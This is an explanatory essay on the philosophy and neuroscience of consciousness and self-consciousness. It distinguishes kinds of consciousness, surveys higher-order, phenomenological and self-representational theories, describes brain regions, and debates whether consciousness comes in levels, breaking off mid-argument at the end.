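# Being conscious and being self-conscious: brain regions, emotion, learning and memory

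## What "conscious" means, and the brain structures in dispute

Consciousness is what a person loses under general anaesthesia and regains on waking. The word also covers individual experiences, such as the taste of coffee or an aching back. Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself. Philosophers have argued about both since antiquity, and laboratory work has grown quickly since 1990, when Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for a search for the "neural correlates of consciousness", the brain activity that goes with experience. There is still no agreed theory, and Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a recent review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Researchers disagree about which parts of the brain matter most, and about whether emotion and memory are part of consciousness or only affect it.

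Some of the disagreement comes from the word "conscious". Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called consciousness a "mongrel concept", meaning that people treat several different ideas as one. He compared them to experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence who used a single word for heat and temperature. When they judged "degree of heat" by whether a source could melt paraffin, source A came out hotter than source B. When they judged it by how much ice each source melted in a given time, B came out hotter than A. Both results were correct because the experimenters were measuring two different things. A neuroscientist who finds that a brain region keeps people awake risks a similar confusion by concluding that experience happens there.

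A case from the philosopher David Armstrong helps distinguish the meanings of "conscious". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2001) describes a distracted driver who "comes to" and remembers nothing of the last stretch of road, although the driver must have been seeing it or the car would have crashed. To extend the case, suppose a woman is driving a colleague home. She is lost in thought about a quarrel with her brother, yet she keeps to her lane and brakes for a cyclist. Then she notices a horn, feels startled, and afterwards wonders how she looks to her passenger.

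### Awake, aware of something, in a conscious state

Rosenthal and Weisberg, in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, separate three uses of the word. A whole person or animal has *creature consciousness* when it is awake and responds to what it senses. Someone asleep, under anaesthetic or in a coma lacks it. The driver has it throughout, even while daydreaming. Explaining it means finding how a waking body differs from a sleeping one, which is a question for biology.

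*Transitive consciousness* is being conscious of something, such as a cyclist, a smell or a pain. The name comes from grammar, because "conscious of" takes an object. A person can be conscious of a thing by sensing it or by thinking of it as present. The driver is conscious of the cyclist in this sense even while lost in thought, since she sees him and brakes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates a problem with the example of a mouse that stays in its hole because it perceives a cat outside. If perceiving the cat is enough, the mouse is conscious of the cat even when its perception is unconscious, which sounds odd. If perceiving is not enough, nobody can call the mouse conscious of the cat without knowing much more about its perceptions. The entry suggests dropping the term. The term seems worth keeping in the weak sense, where perceiving is enough, because it then names something the driver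 certainly does, whatever else is true of her.

*State consciousness* is the property of single mental states that distinguishes a conscious perception, thought or feeling from an unconscious one. In subliminal perception, for instance, a picture influences what people do although they are unaware of seeing it. Few writers before the late nineteenth century needed the distinction. Descartes held that we are aware of every thought as we have it. In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano still believed that all mental states are conscious, though he saw no contradiction in the idea of an unconscious one.

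Rosenthal (1986), in *Two Concepts of Consciousness*, described conscious states as "simply mental states we are conscious of being in". But this awareness makes a state conscious only if it arises in the right way. Berger, in *Kinds of Consciousness*, imagines a therapist who tells a patient that they have negative thoughts about their parents. The patient may believe the therapist, and so become aware of having the thoughts, while the thoughts stay unconscious.

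Everyone would agree that the driver's thoughts about her brother are conscious, but whether she consciously sees the road is disputed. Armstrong used her seeing the road as an example of unconscious perception. Alternatively, she may have experienced the road at the edge of her attention and forgotten it at once. On either account, she would say afterwards that she remembers nothing, so her report can't show which is right. The same problem arises whenever the only evidence that someone had no experience is that they can't recall one.

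Confusing creature consciousness with state consciousness leads to bad inferences. Rosenthal and Weisberg point out that being awake does not show that an animal's mental states are conscious, and those of frogs and lizards may never be. A sleeping person may also have conscious states, as in Berger's example of a lucid dreamer, who knows they are dreaming.

### Experience and access

When the driver notices the horn, she hears a loud, harsh sound. Block calls such experience *phenomenal consciousness*. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he says a mental state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state. He admits that he cannot define it without circularity, so he gives examples such as seeing, hearing, smelling and being in pain.

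She can also use what she hears to conclude that someone behind her is annoyed, check the mirror, and ask her passenger what the other driver wants. Block calls this *access consciousness*, which roughly means that the content of the state is ready for use in reasoning, in the rational control of action and in speech. He treats speech as the least important of these because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees could have access consciousness. The sight of the cyclist a minute earlier moved the driver's foot, but she could not reason about it or mention it, so it had little or no access consciousness. Armstrong's case leaves open whether it had any phenomenal consciousness.

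Block thinks that experience can occur without access. His example is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside the window for some time. He says this person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. He would say the same of the driver if the horn had been blaring for five seconds before she noticed it. He grants that the argument rests on introspection, and a sceptic can answer that the driver heard the horn unconsciously until she noticed it.

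Berger describes some experimental support. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed arrays of letters at people and, once the letters had gone, signalled which row to report. People did well on whichever row he picked, though they could not report the whole array. Block interprets this to mean that they experienced all the letters but had access to only some. Sperling concluded, more modestly, that a brief memory of the whole array outlasts the display, and the result by itself does not require a stronger conclusion.

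Block had to invent a case of access without experience. Damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, leaves people blind in part of the visual field, yet some of them can correctly guess whether a line in the blind area is vertical or horizontal, an ability called blindsight. Block imagined a patient with blindsight who learned to prompt himself, so that the thought of a horizontal line popped into his head without any visual experience. The patient would then have access to information from a part of the field where he sees nothing. Block knew of no actual person like that. Real patients seem to lack both experience of the line and access to it. He therefore warned against inferring from blindsight that the function of experience is to make information usable, since the missing access explains the patients' trouble using the information just as well as the missing experience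 does.

Block takes phenomenal consciousness to be distinct from anything that can be described in terms of thought or function. Rosenthal and Weisberg object that this rules out an ordinary scientific explanation before anyone has looked for one. The objection is fair, but it concerns what Block adds to the idea of experience. We can talk about what it is like to hear a horn without deciding how to explain it.

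The startle that comes next is unpleasant, which makes it a case of *affect*, the term for felt states that are good or bad for the one who has them, including hunger and pleasure. The startle is phenomenally conscious, and the driver has access to it, since she can say that the horn made her jump. She is transitively conscious of the horn and perhaps of her own pounding heart. Cleeremans and colleagues count moods and emotions among the simplest experiences of being a self, so on their view the startle already involves a little self-awareness.

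### Being aware of oneself

In philosophy, self-consciousness means awareness of oneself *as* oneself, not embarrassment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) contrasts it with looking at an old photograph of oneself without realising who is in it. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. He knew all along that the shopper was making a mess, but he stopped looking only when he realised that he was that shopper.

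The most basic thing called self-consciousness is a *sense of ownership*. When the driver is startled, she experiences the startle as hers without having to work out whose it is. Some philosophers hold that every experience includes an implicit self-awareness of this sort, which they call *pre-reflective self-consciousness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* distinguishes it from introspection, recognising oneself in a mirror, using the word "I" and telling a story about oneself.

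Experimenters have found it easier to study ownership of the body. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the rubber-hand illusion, in which a person watches a brush stroke a rubber hand while an experimenter strokes the person's own hidden hand in time with it. People report feeling the touch of the brush they see, so the felt limits of the body can evidently shift. But the procedure doesn't make anyone doubt that the feeling of touch is their own, so the illusion is of little use for studying the ownership of experiences.

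Recognising one's body from the outside is a separate ability. The driver uses it if she glances up and sees her own flushed face in the mirror. In the standard test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, an experimenter marks the face of an anaesthetised chimpanzee and watches how it behaves in front of a mirror once it wakes. Chimpanzees touch the mark, and human infants typically start to do something similar between 18 and 24 months. It is still unclear whether passing the test shows an awareness of oneself as a subject with a point of view, or only an ability to match a reflection to a body.

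*Reflective self-consciousness* is explicit attention to oneself or to one's own mental states. The driver has it when she thinks that she is more rattled than the horn warranted. She may also draw on her life story, telling herself that she has been nervous on the road ever since an accident at nineteen. This involves what Gallagher (2000), in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, calls the "narrative self", which involves identity and continuity across time, in contrast to the "minimal self", which has no extension in time.

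To wonder how she looks to her passenger, the driver must think explicitly about herself and have some idea of what the passenger can see, but she doesn't need a life story. She was already self-conscious earlier in the drive, when she was going over the quarrel with her brother. She was thinking about herself then, including her past, and the road was hardly in her mind. So people don't go through the kinds of consciousness in a fixed order that ends with self-consciousness.

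The psychologist Ulric Neisser listed five selves in 1988, and one exchange of papers in the 1990s contained about 26 notions of the self. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the self doubts that these are different things. Dissociations between kinds of memory may show that separate mechanisms support separate ways of thinking about oneself, but this does not imply a separate self for each.

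### One phenomenon or several?

McBride (1999), in *Consciousness and the state/transitive/creature distinction*, argues that creature, transitive and state consciousness are features of grammar that philosophers have mistaken for features of the mind. McBride says the distinction grew out of habits of speech, and that without independent evidence it would be too great a coincidence if those habits matched the structure of the mind.

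*Why ‘consciousness’ means what it does* describes and rejects a further argument, made by McBride, which starts from the principle that distinct things can occur separately. McBride claims that a creature is conscious when, and only when, it has a conscious mental state, and that it always has such a state when it is conscious of something. McBride concludes that these are all ways of talking about a single thing, conscious experience.

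The reply, which seems right, is that two properties can always occur together and still be different. A conscious person has both conscious and unconscious mental states, so the person's being conscious cannot be what makes some of those states conscious and others not. McBride's claims also depend on what "conscious creature" means. If it means a creature that is awake, the lucid dreamer is a counterexample. If it means a creature that has some experience, then a conscious creature has conscious states by definition, and this is not a discovery about the mind.

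Michael Antony has defended a milder position, that "conscious" has one rich meaning and different contexts emphasize different aspects of it, much as "corrupt" applies to politicians and to governments without being ambiguous. Even someone who rejects both views can learn from them that having three terms is no evidence for three mechanisms in the brain.

### Parts, conditions and influences

The claim that the brainstem, or emotion, "matters" for consciousness could mean any of several things. It could mean that either is a *constituent* of consciousness, which is part of what a conscious experience is, as notes are part of a piano piece. Without a constituent, there is no experience.

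An *enabling condition* is something that consciousness needs in order to occur but that is not part of the experience. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, Tononi and Koch (2015) give as examples a heart that supplies the brain with oxygenated blood and the activity of certain cell groups in the midbrain and brainstem.

A *modulator* changes the strength, content or likelihood of experience, but experience can continue without it. Similarly, opening the lid of a grand piano makes the piece louder, but the piece continues with the lid shut. The coffee the driver drank before setting off is probably a modulator.

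An emotion can be part of one experience without emotion being a constituent of consciousness in general. The driver's startle is part of her experience while she feels it, but she may have felt little or no emotion when she first noticed the horn. If emotion is a constituent of consciousness, some affect, however faint, must have been present even then, and in every other experience she has ever had. Likewise, learning and memory are constituents only if they are present in every experience.

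### The brain structures

The *brainstem* is the stalk that joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain. Its upper part contains the *reticular activating system*, groups of cells that keep the rest of the brain awake, and the *periaqueductal gray*, a midbrain structure with a role in pain, defence and basic emotion. Damage to the reticular activating system can abolish consciousness, according to *From the origins to the stream of consciousness and its neural correlates*. Wakefulness does not guarantee awareness, though. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* describes unresponsive wakefulness, also called the vegetative state, in which patients are awake at times but show no awareness of themselves or their surroundings.

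The *thalamus*, a pair of egg-shaped structures, sits above the brainstem at the centre of the brain. It passes signals from most of the senses to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and receives signals back from it. Damage to one part of the thalamus, the intralaminar nuclei, can also abolish consciousness. Cleeremans and colleagues regard it as well established that the thalamus and cortex together play a large part in consciousness and that the cerebellum, under the back of the brain, does not. The cerebellum has many more neurons, so a region's role in consciousness cannot depend simply on its number of cells.

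The *amygdala*, a small cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe (the side of the brain, near the ear), helps to detect threats and gives events their emotional significance. People need the *hippocampus*, just behind the amygdala, to form lasting new memories of events. The *insula*, an area of cortex in a deep fold at the side of the brain, receives signals from inside the body, such as the driver's quickened heartbeat.

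The *prefrontal cortex*, behind the forehead, supports planning and reasoning and, according to some theories, awareness of one's own mental states. The *posterior cortex*, towards the back of the head, includes the main areas for sight, hearing and touch. Some researchers call part of it the "posterior hot zone" because they think the contents of experience arise there. Others give a larger role to a network that includes the prefrontal cortex.

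Most researchers treat the upper brainstem as an enabling condition for consciousness, but the neuroscientists Bjorn Merker and Jaak Panksepp have argued that experience itself arises there. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls this a minority view that the evidence does not definitively rule out.

Do particular brain regions produce consciousness, and if so, which ones? Are emotion, learning and memory parts of consciousness, or do they only change how much of it there is and what it is about?

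## Does being conscious require being self-conscious? The philosophical arguments

Many philosophers have thought that nobody can have an experience without being in some way aware of having it. Rosenthal and Weisberg find the idea in Aristotle, Descartes, Locke and Kant. Zahavi (2018), in *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, also finds it in Buddhist philosophers who denied that there is a self. If the idea is right, at least a thin kind of self-consciousness is part of consciousness, and the brain activity responsible for it must accompany every experience. Otherwise, an animal could be in pain without being aware of itself.

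### The higher-order argument

Rosenthal holds that conscious states are states we are conscious of being in, and he calls this the *transitivity principle*. The principle fits common sense, since we call a perception unconscious when the person who has it is in no way aware of it. Theories that adopt the principle are called *higher-order* theories because they explain consciousness by a mental state about another mental state.

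A patient known as D.F. illustrates what such theories try to explain. She had damage to both temporal lobes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she did no better than chance when researchers asked her which way a slot was tilted, yet she was almost normal at posting a letter through one, so her brain must have registered the tilt. Higher-order theorists say the perception that guided her hand was unconscious because she was not aware of having it. *First-order* theorists, who explain consciousness without appealing to awareness of one's own states, can answer that the information reached the systems that control movement but was not available for belief and thought.

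William Lycan put the case for higher-order theories as a short argument in 2001, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, sets out. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. A conscious state is a mental state whose owner is aware of being in it.
2. To be aware of something, in this sense, is to have a mental state that is about it.
3. A mental state is about something only if it represents that thing.
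4. So to be aware of a mental state is to represent it.
5. So a conscious state is one that another of its owner's mental states represents.

Premise 1 is the transitivity principle, which first-order theorists reject. Lycan himself later gave up premise 2, because he came to think that people become aware of their own states by attending to them, and that attention does not require a further state that represents them. The word "another" in the conclusion can also be challenged, because a state that represented itself would satisfy everything up to step 4.

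Fred Dretske argued against the transitivity principle with an example in which someone looks carefully at two pictures of spots, identical except that one has an extra spot. The viewer can consciously see the extra spot without noticing that the pictures differ. Dretske concluded that people can have a conscious experience without being aware of having it. Rosenthal and others reply that the viewer may well be aware of seeing the spot, and unaware only that it makes the pictures different. This reply answers the example but gives first-order theorists no new reason to accept the principle.

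### Why the higher-order thought can be unconscious

Rosenthal holds that the awareness is a thought. When the driver consciously hears the horn, she also has a thought that she is hearing a harsh sound. Armstrong, and for many years Lycan, instead attributed the awareness to an inner sense that scans perceptions much as the eyes scan a street. Rosenthal objects that every sense has its own qualities, as sight has colours, and that nobody finds extra qualities belonging to an inner sense.

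An old objection is that any theory of this type leads to an infinite regress:

1. A state is conscious only if its owner is aware of it.
2. That awareness is itself a conscious state.
3. So the owner must be aware of the awareness, through a further conscious state, and so on without end.

Nobody has infinitely many thoughts at once, so one of the premises must be false. Rosenthal rejects premise 2. He says that people who perceive a picture subliminally are conscious of it, since it affects what they do, although their perception of it is not a conscious state. An unconscious thought can make the driver aware of her hearing in the same way. This also keeps the transitivity principle from being circular, because the awareness that makes a state conscious need not be conscious itself.

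The higher-order thought becomes conscious only if the driver has another thought about it. Rosenthal identifies this with introspection, as when the driver turns her attention from the horn to her own reaction. Until then, she is unaware of having higher-order thoughts. The theory therefore predicts that people will not notice such thoughts in ordinary experience, but this also means that ordinary experience provides no direct evidence of them.

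Rosenthal finds indirect evidence in wine tasting. People who learn words for the qualities of wine come to taste differences they could not taste before, and he concludes that a new way of thinking about one's experiences can change what they are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a word such as "oaky" describes the wine, not the experience of tasting it. New concepts may change how people perceive wine without requiring any thought about the experience.

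Alvin Goldman asked why thinking about a perception should make it conscious when thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious. The usual reply is that rocks are not mental states. That is true, but it does not explain how thinking about a mental state makes it conscious.

To have such a thought, roughly "I am hearing a harsh sound", the driver needs a way of thinking about herself and some concept of hearing. She must think of herself *as* herself, as Perry did only at the end of his search for the messy shopper, but she doesn't need a life story or any idea of how she looks to others. In *Being Self-Involved Without Thinking About It*, Sebastián argues that higher-order theorists have underestimated how hard it is to explain thinking of oneself as oneself, and that Rosenthal's account of it demands more mental resources than conscious creatures have.

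David Hume raised an older difficulty in 1739, when he wrote that whenever he looked into himself, he found some particular perception, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, and never a self that had it. Rosenthal answers that people can be aware of something by thinking about it as well as by perceiving it, so failing to perceive a self does not show that they are unaware of one.

### Infants, animals and the demands of thought

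Even this modest amount of thinking may be too much for some creatures that have experiences:

1. A higher-order thought requires a concept of oneself and concepts of mental states.
2. Infants and many animals lack these concepts.
3. Infants and many animals have conscious experiences.
4. So conscious experience does not require higher-order thought.

Peter Carruthers, a higher-order theorist, has rejected premise 3 and accepted that most animals have no phenomenal consciousness. Most higher-order theorists would rather reject premise 2. Rocco Gennaro argues that the concepts can be fairly crude, and cites experiments on scrub jays, which hide food and later remember what they hid, where, and how long ago. He thinks this suggests that the birds have some sense of themselves over time. He also cites rhesus monkeys that preferred to take grapes from a silent container when a human competitor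 was looking away, as if they knew a noise would alert the competitor.

This evidence is a weaker defence of the theory than it looks. A jay could remember when it hid a cricket without thinking of itself as the one who hid it, and a monkey could understand what a rival can hear without thinking about its own hearing. Neither experiment helps the theory with newborn babies. Rosenthal and Weisberg are willing to say that creatures without language have no conscious thoughts, but they allow that such creatures may have conscious sensations, which they suggest might arise as a by-product of learning to register one's own perceptual errors. That would need simpler concepts than "I believe that it is raining", but it would still need some. Many people will be more certain that babies feel pain than they are of any theory that makes it doubtful.

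Adult experience also poses a problem for the theory. Someone looking down on a city from a tower can see trees, roofs, moving cars and pedestrians all at once, which would seem to require either a great many higher-order thoughts or a few immensely complicated ones. Carruthers therefore proposed that, to be conscious, a perception need only be available to higher-order thought, even if the thought doesn't occur. Rosenthal replies that being disposed to think about something makes a person only potentially conscious of it. Another possible answer is Daniel Dennett's view that experience is much patchier than it seems, and that it seems endlessly detailed because we find detail wherever we direct our attention.

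### Thoughts about states that do not exist

A higher-order thought, like any representation, can be wrong. Suppose the driver's visual system registers a red brake light, but her higher-order thought is that she is seeing green. If the light looks red to her, the thought seems not to affect what her experience is like. If it looks green, the perception seems not to affect it. In a more extreme case, she thinks she is seeing green when she is in no visual state at all.

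Rosenthal and Weisberg say that the light would look green in both cases, because consciousness is a matter of how our mental states appear to us. They cite 1977 work by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which found that people are sometimes conscious of themselves as being in states they are not in. Gennaro thinks that when the thought and the perception clash completely, there is no conscious experience of colour. He finds it hard to see how an unconscious thought alone could amount to one.

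Sebastián shows how the extreme case threatens to become a contradiction:

1. To have a conscious experience is to be in a conscious state.
2. A state is conscious if and only if its owner is aware of being in it.
3. A person whose higher-order thought is about a non-existent state has a conscious experience.
4. But the state she is aware of does not exist, so she is not in it, and by premise 1 she has no conscious experience.

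Gennaro would reject premise 3. Sebastián keeps it and argues that "conscious state" means different things in premises 1 and 2. In premise 1 it means the state that gives a person an experience, which for Sebastián is the higher-order state. In premise 2 it means the state that the person is aware of being in, which may not exist. Separating the two meanings removes the contradiction. But the driver is then normally unaware of being in the state that gives her the experience, and the argument began from the idea that such a state is unconscious.

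### Experience as one's own before reflection

Phenomenology, the tradition of Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre, studies the structure of experience as people live through it. Sartre held that all consciousness involves pre-reflective self-consciousness. He did not mean that a second thought accompanies each experience. Harry Frankfurt later compared consciousness to a lamp, which makes itself visible along with whatever it shines on.

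Philosophers now discuss the idea under the names "subjective character" and "for-me-ness". Barbieri (2022) explains in *The debate on the problem of for-me-ness* that, according to its supporters, my conscious states both belong to me and are like something for me. My liver's activity, for example, also belongs to me, but it doesn't feel like anything. Zahavi and Kriegel, in *For-Me-Ness*, compare seeing an apple with remembering a banana. The object and the type of mental act differ, but in both cases the experience is like something *for you*. They say this is true of every experience and is part of what the experience feels like.

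One argument for this, which goes back to Sartre, starts from what people can say about their experiences:

1. If you ask someone what she is doing or experiencing, she can normally answer at once, and the answer is no surprise to her.
2. The best explanation is that she was already aware of the experience before you asked.
3. So her experience included an awareness of itself before she reflected on it.

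Joseph Schear disputes premise 2. He observes that people can say at once that the world is more than five minutes old, though nobody supposes that they were conscious of it all along. Zahavi and Kriegel reply that people have had plenty of time to learn how old the world is, whereas they can report a new experience, such as hearing a knock at the door, the moment it begins. Schear explains such reports by saying that adults can always think about themselves in the first person, and simply do so when someone asks. Zahavi and Kriegel object that some conscious creatures lack this ability. But those creatures cannot answer the question either, so premise 1 does not apply to them, and Schear's explanation covers everyone it does apply to.

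Their better reply is that a capacity needs an explanation, as the thinness of a vase's glass explains why it breaks easily. Perhaps for-me-ness explains the capacity to report. Sebastián, however, sees no need for the experience to include an awareness of itself. If you answer "I'm reading", your experience has to make you aware that you are reading, but it doesn't also have to make you aware that the experience is occurring.

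Zahavi says that critics have mistaken Sartre's argument for his own, which is about how people recognise themselves. In outline:

1. In reflection, people are aware of experiences as their own.
2. To recognise some object as myself, I must find something true of it that I already know to be true of me.
3. If I always learned about myself by recognising an object, each act of recognition would require an earlier one, without end.
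4. So there is an awareness of oneself that does not come from recognising any object, and reflection depends on it.

This is a good argument against the idea that all self-awareness works like recognizing oneself in a photograph, but it is doubtful whether it follows that *every experience* includes self-awareness. A higher-order theorist can agree that a person can think "I" without first identifying herself, and still deny that anything in her experience felt like hers before she had that thought. The argument is also about creatures that reflect, so it needs a further premise to apply to those that never do.

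Howell and Thompson (2016), in *Phenomenally Mine*, set two conditions for "me-ness". It must contribute something to how an experience feels, and it must in some way present or refer to the self. They argue that many descriptions of it fail to meet one of these conditions. For example, I can tell by introspection that an experience is mine, but this does not show that the experience contains a feeling of mineness. I can also tell by introspection that the experience is happening now, but it would be odd to conclude that experiences contain a feeling of "nowness". It may be a brute fact that creatures with the right concepts can ascribe their experiences to themselves.

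They also suspect that people add mineness when they reflect. A tennis player returning a serve may have no sense of herself, and may find one only when she thinks back. If so, believing that sense was there all along is like believing the fridge light is always on because it is on whenever you open the door.

Zahavi replies that if experiences were anonymous before reflection, it would be a mystery how looking at them could make them seem mine. On that view, he adds, someone who said "I have a headache" would be going beyond the evidence, and should say only "There is a headache". But people can introspect only their own headaches, so they could safely say "I have a headache" even if the pain were not labelled as theirs. We cannot use introspection to find out whether experiences are labelled this way before reflection, because introspecting may itself add the label, just as opening a fridge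 door turns on the light.

### Whether experience shows only the world

A further objection is that experience is *transparent*. If you concentrate as hard as you can on your experience of a red rose, all you seem to find is the redness of the rose. The objection can be put like this:

1. When people attend to an experience, they find only the things it is an experience of.
2. If experience included an awareness of itself or of its subject, attending to it would reveal this.
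3. So experience includes no such awareness.

Zahavi and Kriegel accept much of premise 1 for perception, though they doubt that anger and indignation about something differ only in what they present. They reject premise 2, at least if it means that for-me-ness would appear as one more item in experience, like the taste of lemon. They say for-me-ness concerns how we experience things, not what we experience, and that we notice it by seeing what stays the same when everything else changes. This is also their answer to Hume, who was looking for a self as a separate thing.

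Some philosophers compare consciously seeing a lemon with representing the same lemon unconsciously, as in blindsight. The lemon's shape and colour could be the same in both, but only the conscious perception presents them *to someone*. The comparison shows that consciousness depends on more than which objects the mind represents. It does not show that the difference is self-awareness, since a first-order theorist will say that the conscious perception is the one available for belief and desire.

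Dretske took transparency further, saying that everything he was aware of would be the same if he were a zombie (a being with no experience), and that introspection tells us what we are aware of but not that we are aware of it. Zahavi and Kriegel find this unbelievable. They argue that people can tell whether they are just looking at a lemon or also introspecting the experience of looking at it, which would be impossible if the two felt exactly alike. This is a strong reply to Dretske, but it does not affect Howell and Thompson, who think that reflection changes experience.

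### A state that represents itself

Uriah Kriegel tries to keep Rosenthal's principle without requiring a separate thought. *Consciousness as Intransitive Self-Consciousness* (Kriegel, 2003) distinguishes "transitive" from "intransitive" self-consciousness and argues that experience requires the intransitive kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* explains the distinction with two sentences. "I am aware of my perceiving" (transitive) describes a relation between a person and her perceiving, which suggests two mental states, one about the other. "I perceive self-awarely" (intransitive) describes a single state and the way she is in it, just as "quickly" in "she walks quickly" describes how she walks.

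Most of the time this awareness is not the focus of attention. *Subjective Consciousness*, a review of Kriegel's 2009 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, compares it to seeing the envelopes on your desk while you attend to the words on a computer screen. You do see the envelopes, unlike the door behind you. In Kriegel's view, the driver is peripherally aware of hearing the horn while she attends to the horn itself.

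*Subjektivität und Selbstrepräsentationalismus* quotes his own summary of the argument from that book. In plainer words:

1. If an experience is like something for its subject, she must be aware of it.
2. To be aware of it, she must have a representation of it.
3. That representation must belong to the experience itself.
4. So a conscious experience represents itself.

In *Conscious states as objects of awareness*, Gertler (2012) disputes premise 1. She argues that Kriegel's case for it leaves room for a less radical view of how consciousness and awareness are related, one that would keep the main benefits of his theory. Zahavi would object to premise 2 if it makes the experience into an object for its subject. Rosenthal disputes premise 3.

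To support premise 3, Kriegel draws on Brentano's use of the regress argument. Brentano did not believe in unconscious thoughts, so he could not use one to stop the regress, and he concluded that each state represents itself as well as its object. Kriegel accepts that unconscious states exist and admits that Brentano's argument therefore fails. He argues instead that our reason for believing the transitivity principle must come from experience, and that an unconscious thought could not provide that reason. Sebastián replies that it could, because the *content* of the higher-order thought, "I am seeing red", appears in experience, and a person can be aware of that content without being aware of having the thought.

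Self-representation does have an advantage in dealing with empty higher-order thoughts. A state can represent its own occurrence only if it occurs, so it can't be wrong about whether it occurs. But Rosenthal and Weisberg point out that it might still be wrong about what it is like. One part of it might represent something green while another part represents the whole state as an experience of red, and the brake-light problem would return.

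They also argue that a conscious state and the awareness of it cannot be a single state. When I consciously doubt that it will rain, I don't doubt that I am doubting. Being aware of the doubt requires something like an affirmation, and they hold that no single mental state can be both a doubt and an affirmation. This argument depends on their way of counting mental states, which Kriegel need not accept. Theories that explain representation by causes are a bigger problem for him. If a perception represents a horn partly because the horn caused it, it is hard to see how the perception could represent itself, since nothing causes itself.

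### Implicit awareness or thought about oneself

The claim that consciousness requires self-consciousness can be weak or strong. The weak claim is that every experience includes some implicit awareness of itself or of the person who has it. The strong claim is that no one can have an experience without having a thought about herself.

Only Rosenthal's version of the higher-order argument leads to the strong claim, and it needs a premise beyond the transitivity principle. Under that principle, the driver must be aware of her hearing. Rosenthal adds that this awareness is a thought containing "I". The thought is usually unconscious, so his theory does not imply that people constantly reflect on themselves. No argument in this debate implies that having experiences requires reflective self-consciousness.

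Sartre, Zahavi and Kriegel argue only for the weak claim, and it is unclear whether their arguments establish awareness of a *self*. Sebastián stresses that a state can represent itself without representing the person who is in it. In a 2017 paper, to which Zahavi replies, Guillot distinguishes awareness of an experience, awareness of oneself, and awareness of the experience as one's own. She accepts that every experience involves the first, but denies that the other two follow from it.

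Galen Strawson argues that whoever is aware of her own awareness is aware of herself, because awareness is a property of a subject, and to be aware of a thing's property is to be aware of the thing. But this doesn't show that she is aware of herself *as* herself. During his search, Perry was aware of a fact about himself without being aware of himself in that way.

Zahavi uses "minimal self" to mean only the first-personal way in which people have their experiences, so being aware of an experience in that way already involves being aware of a self. He concedes that much of his dispute with philosophers who deny the self is about words. He also says that when he runs for a bus, he is thinking about the bus and is not aware of his experiences as belonging to him. Someone who reports an experience without a self might therefore not be contradicting him. The report would refute the weak claim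 only if the person lacked even the implicit awareness that Zahavi thinks he has when running for a bus.

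## How to tell a part of consciousness from something that changes its level

If Zahavi is right, a thin kind of self-awareness is part of consciousness. People often make a weaker claim about emotion, that it only raises or lowers the level of consciousness. This is a natural view, since a fright wakes someone who is dozing, and the driver is more alert after the horn startles her.

This claim assumes that consciousness has a level, so that a person can have more or less of it. It also assumes that a person with no emotion at all would still have some consciousness. Philosophers and neuroscientists dispute the first assumption, and the second needs evidence that is hard to get.

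### The clinical scale

*What is a global state of consciousness?* (McKilliam, 2020) traces the idea of a level of consciousness to hospital tests such as the Glasgow Coma Scale. Staff separately score eye opening, movement, speech and the reaction of the pupils. A patient who gives a thumbs-up when asked scores higher for movement than one who moves only in response to pain. Staff then add up the scores, and people usually take a higher total to mean that the patient is more conscious.

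Coma is at the bottom of the scale. The eyes stay closed and nobody can rouse the patient. In unresponsive wakefulness, the next level up, the eyes open but the patient does nothing that looks purposeful. Patients in a *minimally conscious state* show some signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes or obeying an occasional command. Full wakefulness is at the top.

Many neurologists use two scales, one for the level of consciousness and one for its content. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (2024), a review of multidimensional models, notes that supporters of this two-scale model put vividness and emotional salience on the content scale. Some of these supporters also wrote a questionnaire about epileptic seizures that puts questions about pleasant and unpleasant emotions in the part on content, next to those about illusions and déjà vu.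 The model that neurologists use most therefore doesn't support the view that emotion changes only the level of consciousness.

### Whether one person can be more conscious than another

In 2016 the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued that no single scale can put these conditions in order. They called them *global states of consciousness*, meaning a person's overall conscious condition. Dreaming and sedation are global states too. One of their arguments is about what it means to be conscious:

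1. To be conscious is to have experience, so that there is something it is like to be you.
2. Either there is something it is like to be you or there isn't.
3. So no conscious person is more conscious than another.

The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020) describes a patient on a hospital trolley as an anaesthetic takes effect. The patient is only partly awake, but there is definitely something it is like to be partly awake. McKilliam compares being conscious to being coloured. A bright shirt is more colourful than a drab one, but the drab shirt is still fully coloured.

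The conclusion doesn't follow, though. A rod is either perfectly straight or bent, but one bent rod can be more bent than another. Lee and Mankowitz (2026) argue in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* that "conscious" sometimes works like "bent", in that any amount is enough to count as conscious but there can be more. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, rejects premise 2 instead, arguing that in some cases it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that someone is having an experience.

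Lee (2023) concludes in *Degrees of Consciousness* that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of it is correct, and that most theories imply that it does. This seems right, because the grammar of "more conscious" can show that the phrase makes sense, but not that it describes a real quantity.

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen's other argument would apply even if consciousness did come in degrees:

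1. Global states differ in several respects, or *dimensions*.
2. One state can be ahead of another on one dimension and behind it on a different one.
3. So there is often no answer to the question of which state is higher.

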